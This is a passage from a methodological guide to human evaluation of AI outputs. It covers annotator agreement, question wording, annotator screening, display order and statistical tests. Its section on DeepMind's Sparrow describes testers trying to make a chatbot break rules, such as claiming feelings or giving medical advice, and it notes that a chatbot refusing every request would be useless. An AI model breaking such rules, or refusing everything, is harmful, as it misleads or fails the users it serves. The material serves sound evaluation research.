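The choice of weights determines whether the five-point scale or the pass-or-fail version looks more reliable after correcting for chance. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. Linear weights increase the penalty in proportion to the distance between two scores, while quadratic weights increase it with the square of the distance and so penalise a one-point difference very little. The quadratic version is so high because the annotators were within one point of each other on 96.7% of the reviews. With only two possible answers there are no near misses, so all versions of kappa give the same number.

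So neither the fall from 0.73 to 0.64 nor the rise from 0.56 to 0.64 directly measures how the merging affected agreement. The fall can still serve as a rough check on the formula from the previous section. Quadratic-weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation, and for a correlation of 0.73 the formula predicts a two-way kappa of about 0.52. The actual figure, 0.64, was higher, but with 90 reviews its margin of error is about ±0.17, so it does not contradict the prediction.

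In both studies, the annotators chose from five levels, and the researchers merged the levels afterwards. Nobody asked the 2026 annotators directly for a yes or no. Dolnicar and colleagues objected to this kind of merging in questionnaire research.

In a 2026 study of grading scales, Li and colleagues found that language models' grades aligned best with human grades on a 0-to-5 scale, so fewer options are not clearly better for automated judges either.

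### Narrower questions with the same kind of answer

The opposite experiment keeps the answer format fixed and makes the question more specific. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, did this with 15 experienced annotators, who chose the better of two responses to each of 20 queries. The final answer was always the same two-way choice, but the preparation differed:

- One group simply chose.
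- Another first assessed each response against a general five-point quality specification.
- The last group first answered between four and eight yes-or-no tests. Four experienced annotators had written these for each query, to check whether the responses were accurate and supported by the source documents.

| Preparation | Agreement | Queries with a unanimous choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 3 of 20 | 0.04 |
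| General specification | 80% | 7 of 20 | 0.32 |
| Yes-or-no tests | 86% | 11 of 20 | 0.52 |

The published counts exactly fit groups of five people if "agreement" means the average share of a group that sided with its majority. Five people tossing coins would average 69% on that measure, so the first group's 71% is barely above chance. Limiting that group to two possible answers did almost nothing to make its members agree on a question as broad as which response is better.

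The general specification raised kappa from 0.04 to 0.32, more than half of the total improvement, without using the yes-or-no tests. Telling people what to consider therefore helped a lot by itself. The tests raised kappa by another 0.20, but they differed from the specification both in requiring yes-or-no answers and in being written for the particular query. A test written for a query about drone regulation can list facts that a good answer should contain, which a general specification cannot do.

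These kappas measure agreement about the final choice, not about the tests. Annotators chose the response that passed more tests 89% of the time, so the four people who wrote the tests largely decided what would count as better, and the annotators applied their decision. Many evaluators would want this, but it means the rise in agreement is not evidence that the annotators came to share an opinion about quality.

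*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison in which the narrow questions had graded answers. Business experts judged six language models' answers to 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe. Two experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, such as reasoning and communication, and ranked all six answers to the question by preference. They also used a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements, written by the question's author, and marked each requirement as a hit, a partial or a miss.

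All three methods put the six answers in order, so Arnal and colleagues could compare the two experts' orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.34 for the preference rankings, 0.35 for the general scores and 0.43 for the checklists. Leaving ties aside, this means two experts put about 67% of pairs of answers in the same order by preference or by general score, and about 71% by checklist, so the specific questions improved agreement only moderately.

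The clinicians in the study by Savkov and colleagues marked each of 904 statements as correct or incorrect and rated its medical importance as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Alpha was 0.67 for correctness and 0.52 for importance. Alpha for importance also varied more between pairs of clinicians, from 0.39 to 0.70. The importance question had three answers instead of two, but a more obvious reason for the lower agreement is that clinicians could check correctness against the list of facts, whereas importance was a matter of medical opinion.

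The list may have been the most valuable part of the method. In an earlier study, clinicians listened to the recordings and identified missing and incorrect items themselves. Alpha for the counts was 0.37 for missing items and 0.54 for incorrect ones, compared with 0.97 and 0.73 with the lists. Savkov and colleagues caution that the results are not directly comparable, because the studies differed in data, size and number of annotators. Still, clinicians in the earlier study also had to decide what counted as a separate item, which the list defines in advance.

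Duan and Li's data show most clearly how much agreement varies from one narrow question to another. Their two annotators scored the 90 reviews and also recorded which of six specific defects each failing review had.

| Defect | Reviews with the defect | Exact matches | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprofessional or hostile | 9 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| Unsubstantiated claims | 14 | 92.2% | 0.70 |
| Bias | 8 | 91.1% | 0.55 |
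| Factual error about the paper | 16 | 78.9% | 0.38 |
| Careless | 5 | 81.1% | 0.19 |
| Not constructive | 3 | 94.4% | −0.03 |

Kappa for the six yes-or-no judgements ranges from almost perfect to slightly worse than chance, even though all six concern something more specific than quality. The broad pass-or-fail verdict, with a kappa of 0.64, was more reliable than four of them. Hostile language is visible in the review itself, but to spot a factual error, an annotator has to notice that a claim sounds doubtful and then find the relevant place in the paper. The figures for the last two defects mean little because so few reviews had those defects.

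The procedure also made the defect verdicts depend on the broad verdict. Annotators could mark defects only in reviews they scored below 4, so when one annotator passed a review and the other failed it, they also had to disagree about at least one defect. This happened with 14 of the 90 reviews. Asking separate yes-or-no questions about every review might have produced better agreement.

### Where graded ratings did as well

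Most of the studies so far favour narrow yes-or-no questions. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*. They collected about 100,000 human judgements of how well images from four AI image generators matched the prompts. Some annotators gave graded ratings of the overall match, while others answered yes-or-no questions about parts of the prompt. For a prompt such as "1 cat and 3 dogs", one question might be whether the image shows three dogs.

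Half of the 2,000 prompts came from a set the researchers had designed to test particular skills, such as counting objects or writing text in an image. They drew the other half from existing collections. The table shows alpha for each generator.

| Generator | Designed prompts: rating | Designed prompts: yes or no | Collected prompts: rating | Collected prompts: yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
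| Muse | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SDXL | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| SD1.5 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

On the designed prompts, yes-or-no questions scored 0.14 to 0.18 higher than ratings for every generator. On the collected prompts, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.64 for ratings and 0.66 for yes-or-no questions. That small lead depends on SD1.5, the oldest generator, for which the ratings were unusually inconsistent. Wiles and colleagues suspect that its poorer images caused this. For the other three generators, ratings averaged 0.73 and yes-or-no questions 0.66.

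One possible explanation is that a prompt designed to test one skill leads to clear questions, while a prompt from an existing collection may contain many details that are open to interpretation. Wiles and colleagues found that some prompts were hard to judge whatever the format. To judge "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", an annotator has to know what the Scottish soft drink looks like, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a sculpture is "futuristic".

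The study also included a third format, in which annotators judged the prompt word by word. This format had the highest agreement on the collected prompts, with an average alpha of 0.76. Choosing between two images had the lowest agreement, with average alphas of 0.45 on the collected prompts and 0.49 on the designed ones.

### Effects on the final result

Changing the rating format can also change which system scores higher, even when the outputs stay the same. This happened with the image generators but not in the summary study by Krishna and colleagues. On the collected prompts, SD1.5 scored almost as high as the best generator, SDXL, in graded ratings (0.67 against 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1). On yes-or-no questions it scored lowest, at 0.76, while the other three generators scored between 0.83 and 0.86.

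Yes-or-no scores and graded ratings can disagree without either being wrong. When a yes-or-no score is the share of listed details that appear in an image, every detail counts equally. A person rating the whole image can give more weight to a missing main subject than to a wrong background colour, or be swayed by how good the image looks. Krishna and colleagues also gave all clauses equal weight, but acknowledged that some may matter more. Finch and colleagues thought a 1-to-5 rating of the whole conversation might be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and recommended adding yes-or-no labels to find a chatbot's specific strengths and weaknesses.

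A shared reference can raise agreement and still shift the result. After the clinicians in the medical study had judged the notes against the lists, they listened to the recordings and corrected their verdicts. On average, each clinician changed 35 of the 904 verdicts on correctness, 30 of them from incorrect to correct. For example, a list might record that a patient felt cold but leave out that the patient had needed to wear extra clothes, so a note that mentioned the clothes would look wrong. Because of such gaps, the lists made the notes appear about 3 percentage points less accurate than the clinicians judged them after hearing the recordings. Making a list for a ten-minute consultation also took about an hour, although evaluators can reuse it for any number of systems.

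Finally, how intermediate ratings are counted affects how many outputs succeed. In *EuroExec*, a partly met requirement counts as half, and a model "solves" a question if it meets at least 60% of the checklist and averages at least 3 out of 5 on the general qualities. Suppose an answer fully meets five of ten requirements, partly meets two and misses three, and its general scores are high enough. It gets exactly 60%, so the question counts as solved. If the experts could only say yes or no, the same answer would get 50% and fail if they treated partial as no, or 70% if they treated it as yes. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions under the half-credit rule. A yes-or-no scale could have raised or lowered that figure depending on how strict the experts were, even if they agreed about the content of every answer.

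## How is a question written so that it tests one behaviour?

A good question leaves annotators little to decide for themselves. Before annotators see any outputs, the evaluator chooses one behaviour, writes an item to elicit it and defines what counts as a yes. This preparation can affect agreement more than the answer format does.

### From a behaviour to a question

The behaviour has to be narrow enough that an output cannot partly show it. "Good grammar" covers dozens of behaviours, so a question should ask about just one of them, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A question that contains "and" often needs splitting. For example, "Is the response correct and polite?" has no useful answer when the response is correct but rude.

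The item must then elicit the behaviour in a form where success and failure look different. Isabelle and colleagues therefore favoured cases where an error would show in the form of a French word. In "She promised her brother not to be arrogant", the woman is the one who must not be arrogant, so the French adjective should be the feminine "arrogante". A system that always uses the masculine "arrogant" will fail. In "She asked her brother not to be arrogant", the masculine form is correct, so the same system will pass without identifying who must not be arrogant.

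The paper prints the outputs of three systems, and all three passed the "asked" sentence but failed the "promised" sentence and two others like it. Their 25% success rate on this type of item came entirely from the "asked" sentence. Passing that sentence is weak evidence of skill because a system can do so by default, but the sentence is still useful for comparison.

Next, the evaluator has to say what counts as a yes, especially in awkward cases. For example, Google's system translated "Their repeated failures to report the problem should have alerted us" using a singular noun for "failures" and a singular verb, so the verb agreed with the French subject but not the English one. Isabelle and colleagues counted this as a success because they required agreement with the translated subject. Without such a rule, two careful annotators could give opposite answers. Annotators were also told to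 rely on their own knowledge of French, so an output did not have to resemble the reference translation.

Verdicts can be hard to interpret when the guidelines do not specify what to look for. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators labelled language that expresses an attitude. The researchers struggled to assess the labels because they did not know what the annotators had focused on. They concluded that guidelines must specify whether to look for stated attitudes, implied ones or both.

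Examples of both yes and no answers help too. Finch and colleagues asked whether a chatbot's message was antisocial, and listed what counts (such as clearly insulting the other speaker) and what doesn't (such as arguing in good faith). If someone mentions a trip with a friend and the chatbot replies that the friend sounds annoying, the answer is yes. If someone says that pizza is the best food and the chatbot replies "You're crazy", the answer is no, because the likely purpose is to express an opinion. Annotators who were still unsure had to consider whether most people would find the message shockingly inappropriate.

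Finally, annotators need an instruction to ignore every fault except the one being tested, which is hard to do. *VABench* (2026), which has people judge AI agents on nine yes-or-no criteria, warns that annotators may infer their answers from whether the agent succeeded overall. Something similar may have happened in the translation study. For "We and they are on different courses", the researchers' neural system wrote the French for "We and we are on different courses". The verb is the same as in the reference and agrees with its subject, but at most one of the three annotators passed it.

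### Rewriting "Is the answer safe?"

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their chest has hurt since this morning, and asks whether to take one of their father's heart tablets. "Is the answer safe?" leaves annotators to weigh the drug, the possible emergency and the tone. An evaluator could ask three narrower questions instead:

| Question | Example of yes | Example of no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer tell the user to take the tablet? | "One tablet should be fine." | "These tablets widen the blood vessels." |
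| Does it tell the user to get medical help today? | "Call an ambulance now." | "See a doctor if this keeps happening." |
| Does it claim medical training or experience? | "In my years as a nurse, I saw this often." | "Doctors usually take chest pain seriously." |

A yes means failure on the first and third questions but success on the second, so the evaluator has to account for this before adding up the answers.

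Now suppose the chatbot answers: "Don't take the tablet. It's probably indigestion, so rest and see how you feel tomorrow." The answer to all three questions is no. The response passes the first and third questions and fails the second.

The user's message is a good test for the first two questions but a poor one for the third, because nothing in it would prompt the chatbot to claim medical training. A user who asks "Are you a doctor?" would test that better.

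Broad labels can be unstable in difficult cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel user requests as harmful or harmless, and 27.5% of the requests received a different label from the one in the original dataset. The figure is probably lower for ordinary requests, because the study selected requests that a strong automatic filter had misclassified.

In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), by contrast, three trained experts judged the safety of responses using a written specification for each category of harm. All three agreed on 97.88% of cases before discussion. The experts' training and the mix of cases may explain much of the difference.

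### Evidence that wording matters

An experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) gave three groups of annotators the same 200 Twitter posts with different instructions:

- One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"
- Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines.
- The last group answered the same question about criteria, but had only a short definition of hate speech.

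Kappa was 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the group with the short definition. It was just as low for the group that gave personal opinions. Asking about "criteria" instead of personal opinions therefore improved agreement only when annotators had detailed guidelines.

More specific wording also helps with graded answers. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) tested two rating forms on 200 captioned images, half of them real photographs and half made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. One form used typical wording for a five-point scale. The other described more precisely how well the image matched the caption, and asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated instead of asking about its general quality.

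The more specific form raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.26 on the question about matching the caption, and from 0.18 to 0.39 on the other question. Both forms used graded answers, so the improvement cannot come from switching to yes-or-no answers. The second comparison is less direct because looking real and being good are different qualities.

Agreement was still low with the better wording, and it depended on the images. When Otani and colleagues later used the specific form with deliberately difficult prompts, alpha was 0.19 for the match with the prompt and 0.13 for realism.

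### Training and screening annotators

Otani and colleagues also kept the specific wording and varied who could take part. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

| Who could take part | Alpha, realism | Alpha, match with caption | Average realism score of AI images (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with a good record | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.81 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.83 |
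| The same, after a short skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 2.71 |
| Workers with Amazon's "Master" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 2.65 |

Among the least-screened workers, the specific wording produced about as little agreement as the typical wording had among better-screened workers. The least-screened workers were also the fastest, which suggests inattention. They rated the AI images about a point more realistic than the other groups did, so screening changed the ratings as well as the agreement.

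Finch and colleagues developed their questions through repeated pilots with students. In the first round, annotators looked for four to nine behaviours at a time, and alpha was only 0.18. The students said they had too much to keep track of. In the next round, they looked for one to four related behaviours at a time, and alpha was 0.49. More of the annotators in that round were graduates, but alpha also rose among graduates alone, from 0.39 to 0.50. The conversations also changed between rounds, and the 0.39 comes from only two conversations, so these results at most suggest that shorter lists improve agreement.

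The pilots also showed which mistakes people kept making. Finch and colleagues used these mistakes to list cases that did and didn't fit each definition, then built three training conversations per task to cover them. Annotators judged each conversation without seeing the correct answers, then saw where they had gone wrong and why. The third conversation was an exam. Annotators qualified if they made mistakes on fewer than two chatbot messages in the tasks on antisocial and incomprehensible messages, and on fewer than three in the other six tasks.

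When four undergraduates tried the training, their answers generally improved from one practice conversation to the next. Their agreement (alpha) on new conversations was 0.43, or 0.45 for those who passed, no better than in the previous round. Finch and colleagues considered this pilot too small to show whether screening helped.

Training and screening can raise agreement without making the questions clearer. The researchers wrote the correct answers, so a screening exam removes people who disagree with them, including those who disagree for a good reason. High agreement among those who remain shows that people can learn to apply the definition, but an untrained reader may understand the question differently.

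### Sparrow and its rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked narrow questions about the conduct of Sparrow, a chatbot that they worked on at the AI company DeepMind and that could search the web for answers. They wrote 23 rules in ordinary language, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", rather than asking only whether Sparrow behaved well. Each rule was short and made sense without the others. Some stated an exception. For example, Sparrow was not allowed to offer financial advice but could answer general questions about investment.

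Each participant saw one rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The participant therefore did the item writer's job of making the behaviour likely to arise. The participant then chose one of five answers: Sparrow definitely broke the rule, probably broke it, probably followed it or definitely followed it, or the participant was unsure. Glaese and colleagues merged these into "break" and "follow" and dropped the unsure answers, so their two-way verdicts came from a five-option question rather than a direct yes-or-no one.

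The best version of Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations. In the data that Glaese and colleagues collected from many models during development, the rate ranged from 8% for giving legal advice to 41% for claiming feelings or opinions. These figures describe chatbots from 2022 that testers were trying to get to break the rules, and the mix of models and the amount of data differed from rule to rule.

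Giving participants one rule to target helped them find violations of it. People who targeted financial advice were more likely to elicit it than people who looked for harm in general, even though the second group's instructions listed all the specific harm rules.

To compare agreement, Glaese and colleagues had new raters judge 1,078 conversations against each specific harm rule and against one general rule forbidding any statement that could be considered harmful. Two raters judged each conversation for each rule. Alpha was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) for whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) for whether it had broken the general one. The two intervals are only 0.01 apart. Raters could also agree that the chatbot had broken a specific rule while disagreeing about which one.

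Agreement varied between rules and was low for subtle ones, such as the rule against microaggressions (remarks that convey bias indirectly). Some rules also covered more than one behaviour. The medical rule, for example, required Sparrow not to give an impression of medical expertise, not to offer medical advice, and to suggest asking a doctor instead. A rater might hesitate over a response that gives advice and then suggests a doctor.

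In *BabelSafe* (2026), which covers 13 language settings, annotators also saw one safety rule at a time and said whether a text broke it. Their answers matched the dataset's model-generated labels 88.1% of the time for the original user requests but only 72.6% for chatbot responses. Evidently, a stated rule still leaves room for interpretation when people apply it to a response.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

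A question is valid if its answers measure what the evaluator wants to know, and high agreement does not guarantee that. For example, annotators could agree perfectly on whether the verbs in a set of translations are correct, but their answers wouldn't show whether the translations are usable, because there could be serious errors in other words.

A set of narrow questions can also miss problems. When people tried to make DeepMind's chatbot break the general harm rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered. Other problems show up only across many conversations. As Glaese and colleagues point out, a chatbot could follow the rule against stereotypes and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists.

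Badly chosen criteria can lead people to wrong answers. In *RubricBench* (2026), annotators used lists of criteria to choose the better of two responses, a task where guessing would be right about half the time. They chose correctly 92.0% of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61.0% of the time with criteria written by a language model.

Annotators may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied labels for whether a summary is faithful to its source. Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators accept a summary if most of its sentences are supported.

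Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence gives a three-sentence summary a score of 0, while averaging over the sentences gives 0.67. Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence in four existing collections of summaries, then checked which score correlated better with the label for the whole summary. The average correlated better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

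A less interesting explanation is that one mistake by a language model can change the strict score completely but the average only a little. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate the models had to be for the comparison to work, then checked 100 summaries by hand and found that all five models were accurate enough.

They also reviewed 78 of the sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported.

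The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest, because the two collections with the clearest results were messy. In one, more than half of the sentences in the hand-checked sample were fragments or otherwise unclear. In the other, the errors were often website text that had leaked into the summary. It is also unclear from the results whether annotators forgave the errors or missed them.

"Is this summary faithful?" combines several questions, one for each sentence of the summary. If annotators answer from a general impression, they can agree with each other without applying the definition. It is safer to ask about each sentence and have a program apply the strict rule to the answers. Even a sentence may be too large a unit, since Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided sentences into separate claims.

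### Ways to catch other errors

Short items, like those in the translation study, reduce the chance of unrelated errors, but they miss any weakness that appears only in longer text. Neural translation systems of the time got worse as sentences grew longer, and Isabelle and colleagues acknowledged that their test could not detect this.

Another solution is to collect a separate overall judgement, because a chatbot that always says "I can't answer that" would break none of Sparrow's harm rules but would be useless. Glaese and colleagues also asked people to choose the best of several responses, and reported how often people preferred each model and how often it broke the rules. The language-model judge in *Beyond Binary Labels* also gives a usefulness score from 0 to 3 with its safety verdict.

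Evaluators can also ask several narrow questions about each output, but combining the answers creates a new standard. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), language models judged whether responses were faithful to their sources. They passed 80.6% of the responses that human annotators had accepted when they had no checklist, but 41.2% when they used ten checks. One check ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and about half of a sample of 40 acceptable answers failed it. Those answers had to combine information from several passages, which the human annotators had allowed. Reporting the result of each check separately would at least show which one was responsible.

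## How are outputs grouped and shuffled?

The evaluator has to decide which outputs an annotator sees together and in what order. Showing several systems' outputs under one question reduces reading and helps annotators judge the systems more consistently. But it lets one output influence the verdict on another, and randomizing the order only spreads that influence across the systems without removing it.

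### The 2017 layout

In the translation study, Isabelle and colleagues showed the four unnamed translations of a sentence together under one question, in random order. They also gave each annotator the 108 questions in random order.

If they had shown one translation at a time, each annotator would have met every sentence, question and reference four times.

| Texts for each annotator to read | Four outputs together | One output at a time |
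|---|---|---|
| English sentences | 108 | 432 |
| Questions | 108 | 432 |
| Reference translations | 108 | 432 |
| Outputs | 432 | 432 |
| Total | 756 | 1,728 |

Grouping removes 56% of the texts but probably saves less than 56% of the time, because people reread a familiar sentence quickly and still have to give 432 verdicts.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured the time saved in a more demanding task. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each passage from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen.

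| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two annotators' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points |

Nearly all of the time saving came from adding the second translation. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three at once, which was fastest and had the best agreement. Only one of six annotators felt able to handle four. Four is probably easier when the annotator only has to check one verb in a short sentence.

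### Hidden names and random order

Hiding the systems' names prevents favouritism, since an annotator who knew which translation was Google's might have judged it more leniently. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, describes it as standard in the field for raters to see only the labels "Translation A" and "Translation B".

The order also has to change from item to item, or annotators could learn that A is usually better. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for collecting human judgements of translations, shuffles the systems for each document unless the evaluator turns this off. Even with shuffling, annotators can recognise the type of system from its output. A French speaker who knew machine translation could probably guess that "aurait dû nous a alertés" came from a phrase-based system.

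Random order also spreads position effects over the systems. If annotators read the first translation most carefully, each system benefits about a quarter of the time. With 108 items, a system should come first 27 times on average, but chance could easily make it 22 or 32. An evaluator who wants exact balance can use a Williams square, which for four systems consists of these orders:

- A, B, D, C
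- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Across the four orders, each system appears once in each position and once immediately after each of the others. Using each order for 27 of the 108 items would balance the set exactly. The gain from balancing may be small, since Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation's position on the screen had very little effect on its score.

Shuffling the questions into a different order for each annotator spreads fatigue over all kinds of items. If the syntactic items always came last, fatigue would affect the syntactic results more than the others. Fatigue affects every system about equally even without shuffling, because all four translations of a sentence appear together. When annotators see one output at a time, shuffling also protects the comparison between systems, because otherwise one system's outputs might all come at the end of a long session.

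### How neighbouring outputs affect each other

Verdicts on outputs shown side by side are not independent. Suppose annotators are deciding whether a chatbot's reply contains unsolicited praise, and the reply begins "Great question!" They may answer yes if it appears next to three plain replies, but no if it appears next to three gushing ones.

Zouhar and colleagues could measure this effect because the same system appeared beside different neighbours. A stronger neighbour lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points out of 100 on average. The systems' averages ranged from 64.5 to 83.2 when three translations were on screen, so the effect was too small to affect the ranking much. If annotators' impressions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a half-point shift would change about one yes-or-no verdict in 200, or two of the 432 in the 2017 study. It would change more verdicts if many outputs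 were close to the boundary between yes and no.

Outputs shown on the same screen also received more similar scores than outputs on different screens. When each screen showed three outputs, two scores differed by an average of 12.9 points within a screen and 17.8 points across screens. Zouhar and colleagues interpret this as better consistency, but it also shows that an annotator's scores for one screen are not independent.

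Besides being faster, viewing translations side by side helps annotators notice an error in one that they have seen in the other. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time and in pairs. The table shows how often they marked an error in both translations when both contained it.

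| Pairs of systems | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, shown together | 27% | 68% |
| Chinese–English, not shown together | 27% | 47% |
| English–German, shown together | 45% | 79% |
| English–German, not shown together | 46% | 64% |

The "not shown together" rows come from the same annotation rounds but cover pairs of systems that never appeared on the same screen. Consistency rose for these pairs too, which Song and colleagues attribute to annotators becoming more aware of errors. Practice could also explain the rise, because the one-at-a-time judgements date from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024. But practice can't easily explain why pairs shown together, which started at about the same level, ended up 15 to 21 points higher than pairs that weren't.

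The benefit should also apply to yes-or-no questions. If two systems both write "aurait" where the verb should be plural, an annotator who sees both outputs together is unlikely to pass one and fail the other.

### Effects of the previous answer

Earlier items can influence a verdict even when they are no longer on the screen. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed two-way judgements from online workers, who decided whether one text followed from another in one task and which of two events happened first in the other. The analysis controlled for the experts' answer to each item and how often each worker answered "true" overall.

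Workers were less likely to answer "true" if they had just answered "true". The effect was statistically significant in both tasks among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time. If such a worker had a 50% chance of answering "true" to an item after a "false", the fitted model predicts that the chance after a "true" would be about 46% in the first task and 36% in the second.

Mathur and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is the gambler's fallacy, where people who expect a mixture of answers feel that a run of the same answer is due to end. The other is contrast, where a clear example of "true" makes the next case look weaker. When outputs are grouped, either could make an annotator who has just answered yes three times lean towards no on the fourth.

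The effect ran the other way when workers rated translations on a 100-point scale. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate random order for each worker, as in the 2017 translation study. The previous item then differs between workers, so its influence tends to average out.

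Order effects also appear in judgements of offensive language. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which annotators decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech with one order of the two questions and 39.3% with the other. An evaluator who asks several narrow questions about each output may therefore want to vary the order of the questions too. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues as evidence that the order of the texts also matters. One of the Estonian annotators noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective.

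AI judges show a similar pattern. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three language models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap could arise without any order effect, because each batch contained every proposal once and so had slightly fewer good ones left after an acceptance. But the effect remained in all three judges after statistically controlling for each proposal's quality.

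Li and Ding also showed that averaging over shuffled batches can misstate the difference in quality between two groups of items, although with enough batches it finds the best single item under mild conditions. In their model, context greatly changes a borderline item's chance of acceptance but barely changes a near-certain item's. Two groups with the same average quality can therefore have different acceptance rates if one contains more borderline items, and adding more shuffled batches does not remove the difference.

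### Which annotator judges which outputs

In the 2017 study, every annotator judged every output. Larger studies usually divide the outputs among annotators, and the division can favour one system. Suppose two systems are equally good, but Anna passes 70% of outputs and Ben passes 50%. If Anna judges 60% of the first system's outputs and 40% of the second's, and Ben judges the rest, the systems' success rates will be 62% and 58%, a gap due entirely to how the outputs were assigned.

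Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested ways to avoid this. Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the share of pairs of runs of the same kind of study that agree. Two runs agree if every significant difference between systems in the first run has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. For example, if the first run finds system A significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D, the second run must also score A above B and C above D.

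They collected error markings from professional translators for 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for every output. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these judgements, and compared three rules for assigning the work:

- The same annotator judges every system's translation of a document.
- Each annotator judges equally many outputs from every system, but possibly of different documents.
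- Outputs go to annotators without any restriction.

Giving one annotator all the translations of a document produced the most stable rankings overall. For English–German, it roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. Only balancing how many outputs each annotator judged from each system also helped a lot, but generally less, because an annotator can be strict about one kind of text and lenient about another. The annotators in this study were translators who saw one translation at a time, so the improvement came from how translations were assigned, not from viewing them side by side.

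Riley and colleagues also recommend giving annotators equal shares of the work, though their evidence was mixed. Rankings were more stable with equal shares for English–German, but with very unequal shares for English–Chinese. With a fixed budget, judging each document once gave more stable rankings than judging half as many documents twice.

A later method for ranking AI agents, *STABLEVAL* (2026), estimates how reliable each annotator is and accounts for this in the scores. It defines stability by whether the ranking holds when the evaluator uses only some of the annotators. A ranking can be stable in either sense and still be wrong. If every annotator prefers long answers, for example, a study can produce the same wrong ranking every time.

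### Comparing two systems on the same items

When two systems answer the same items, a statistical test should compare them item by item. The example below shows two possible sets of results for 108 items. In both, system A passes 60 items and system B passes 50.

| | First set of results | Second set of results |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 48 | 25 |
| Only A passes | 12 | 35 |
| Only B passes | 2 | 25 |
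| Neither passes | 46 | 23 |

McNemar's test uses only the items on which the systems got different verdicts. If the systems were equally good, each of those items would be as likely to favour A as B. In the first set, 12 of the 14 items favour A, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only 1.3% of the time. In the second, 35 of 60 favour A, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 25% of the time.

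With larger counts, evaluators can use a formula instead. If b items favour A and c favour B, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The statistic is 7.1 for the first set and 1.7 for the second, so only the first is significant at the 5% level, which requires a value above 3.84. A test for two unrelated samples would use only the totals of 60 and 50, so it would give a probability of about 17% for both sets and miss the difference in the first.

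In the 2017 results, for example, Google's system passed 28 of the 38 syntactic items by majority verdict, and the researchers' neural system passed 13. The published rates for each type of item imply that Google's system alone passed 16 to 19 of them, and the neural system alone passed 1 to 4. Coin tosses would produce a split this uneven less than 0.3% of the time.

But McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent, which is doubtful here. Six of the 38 sentences end a clause with a preposition, like "the girl whom he was dancing with". Google's system passed all six and the neural system passed none. A system that can handle this construction in one sentence can probably handle it in the others, so the six results are closer to one independent result than to six.

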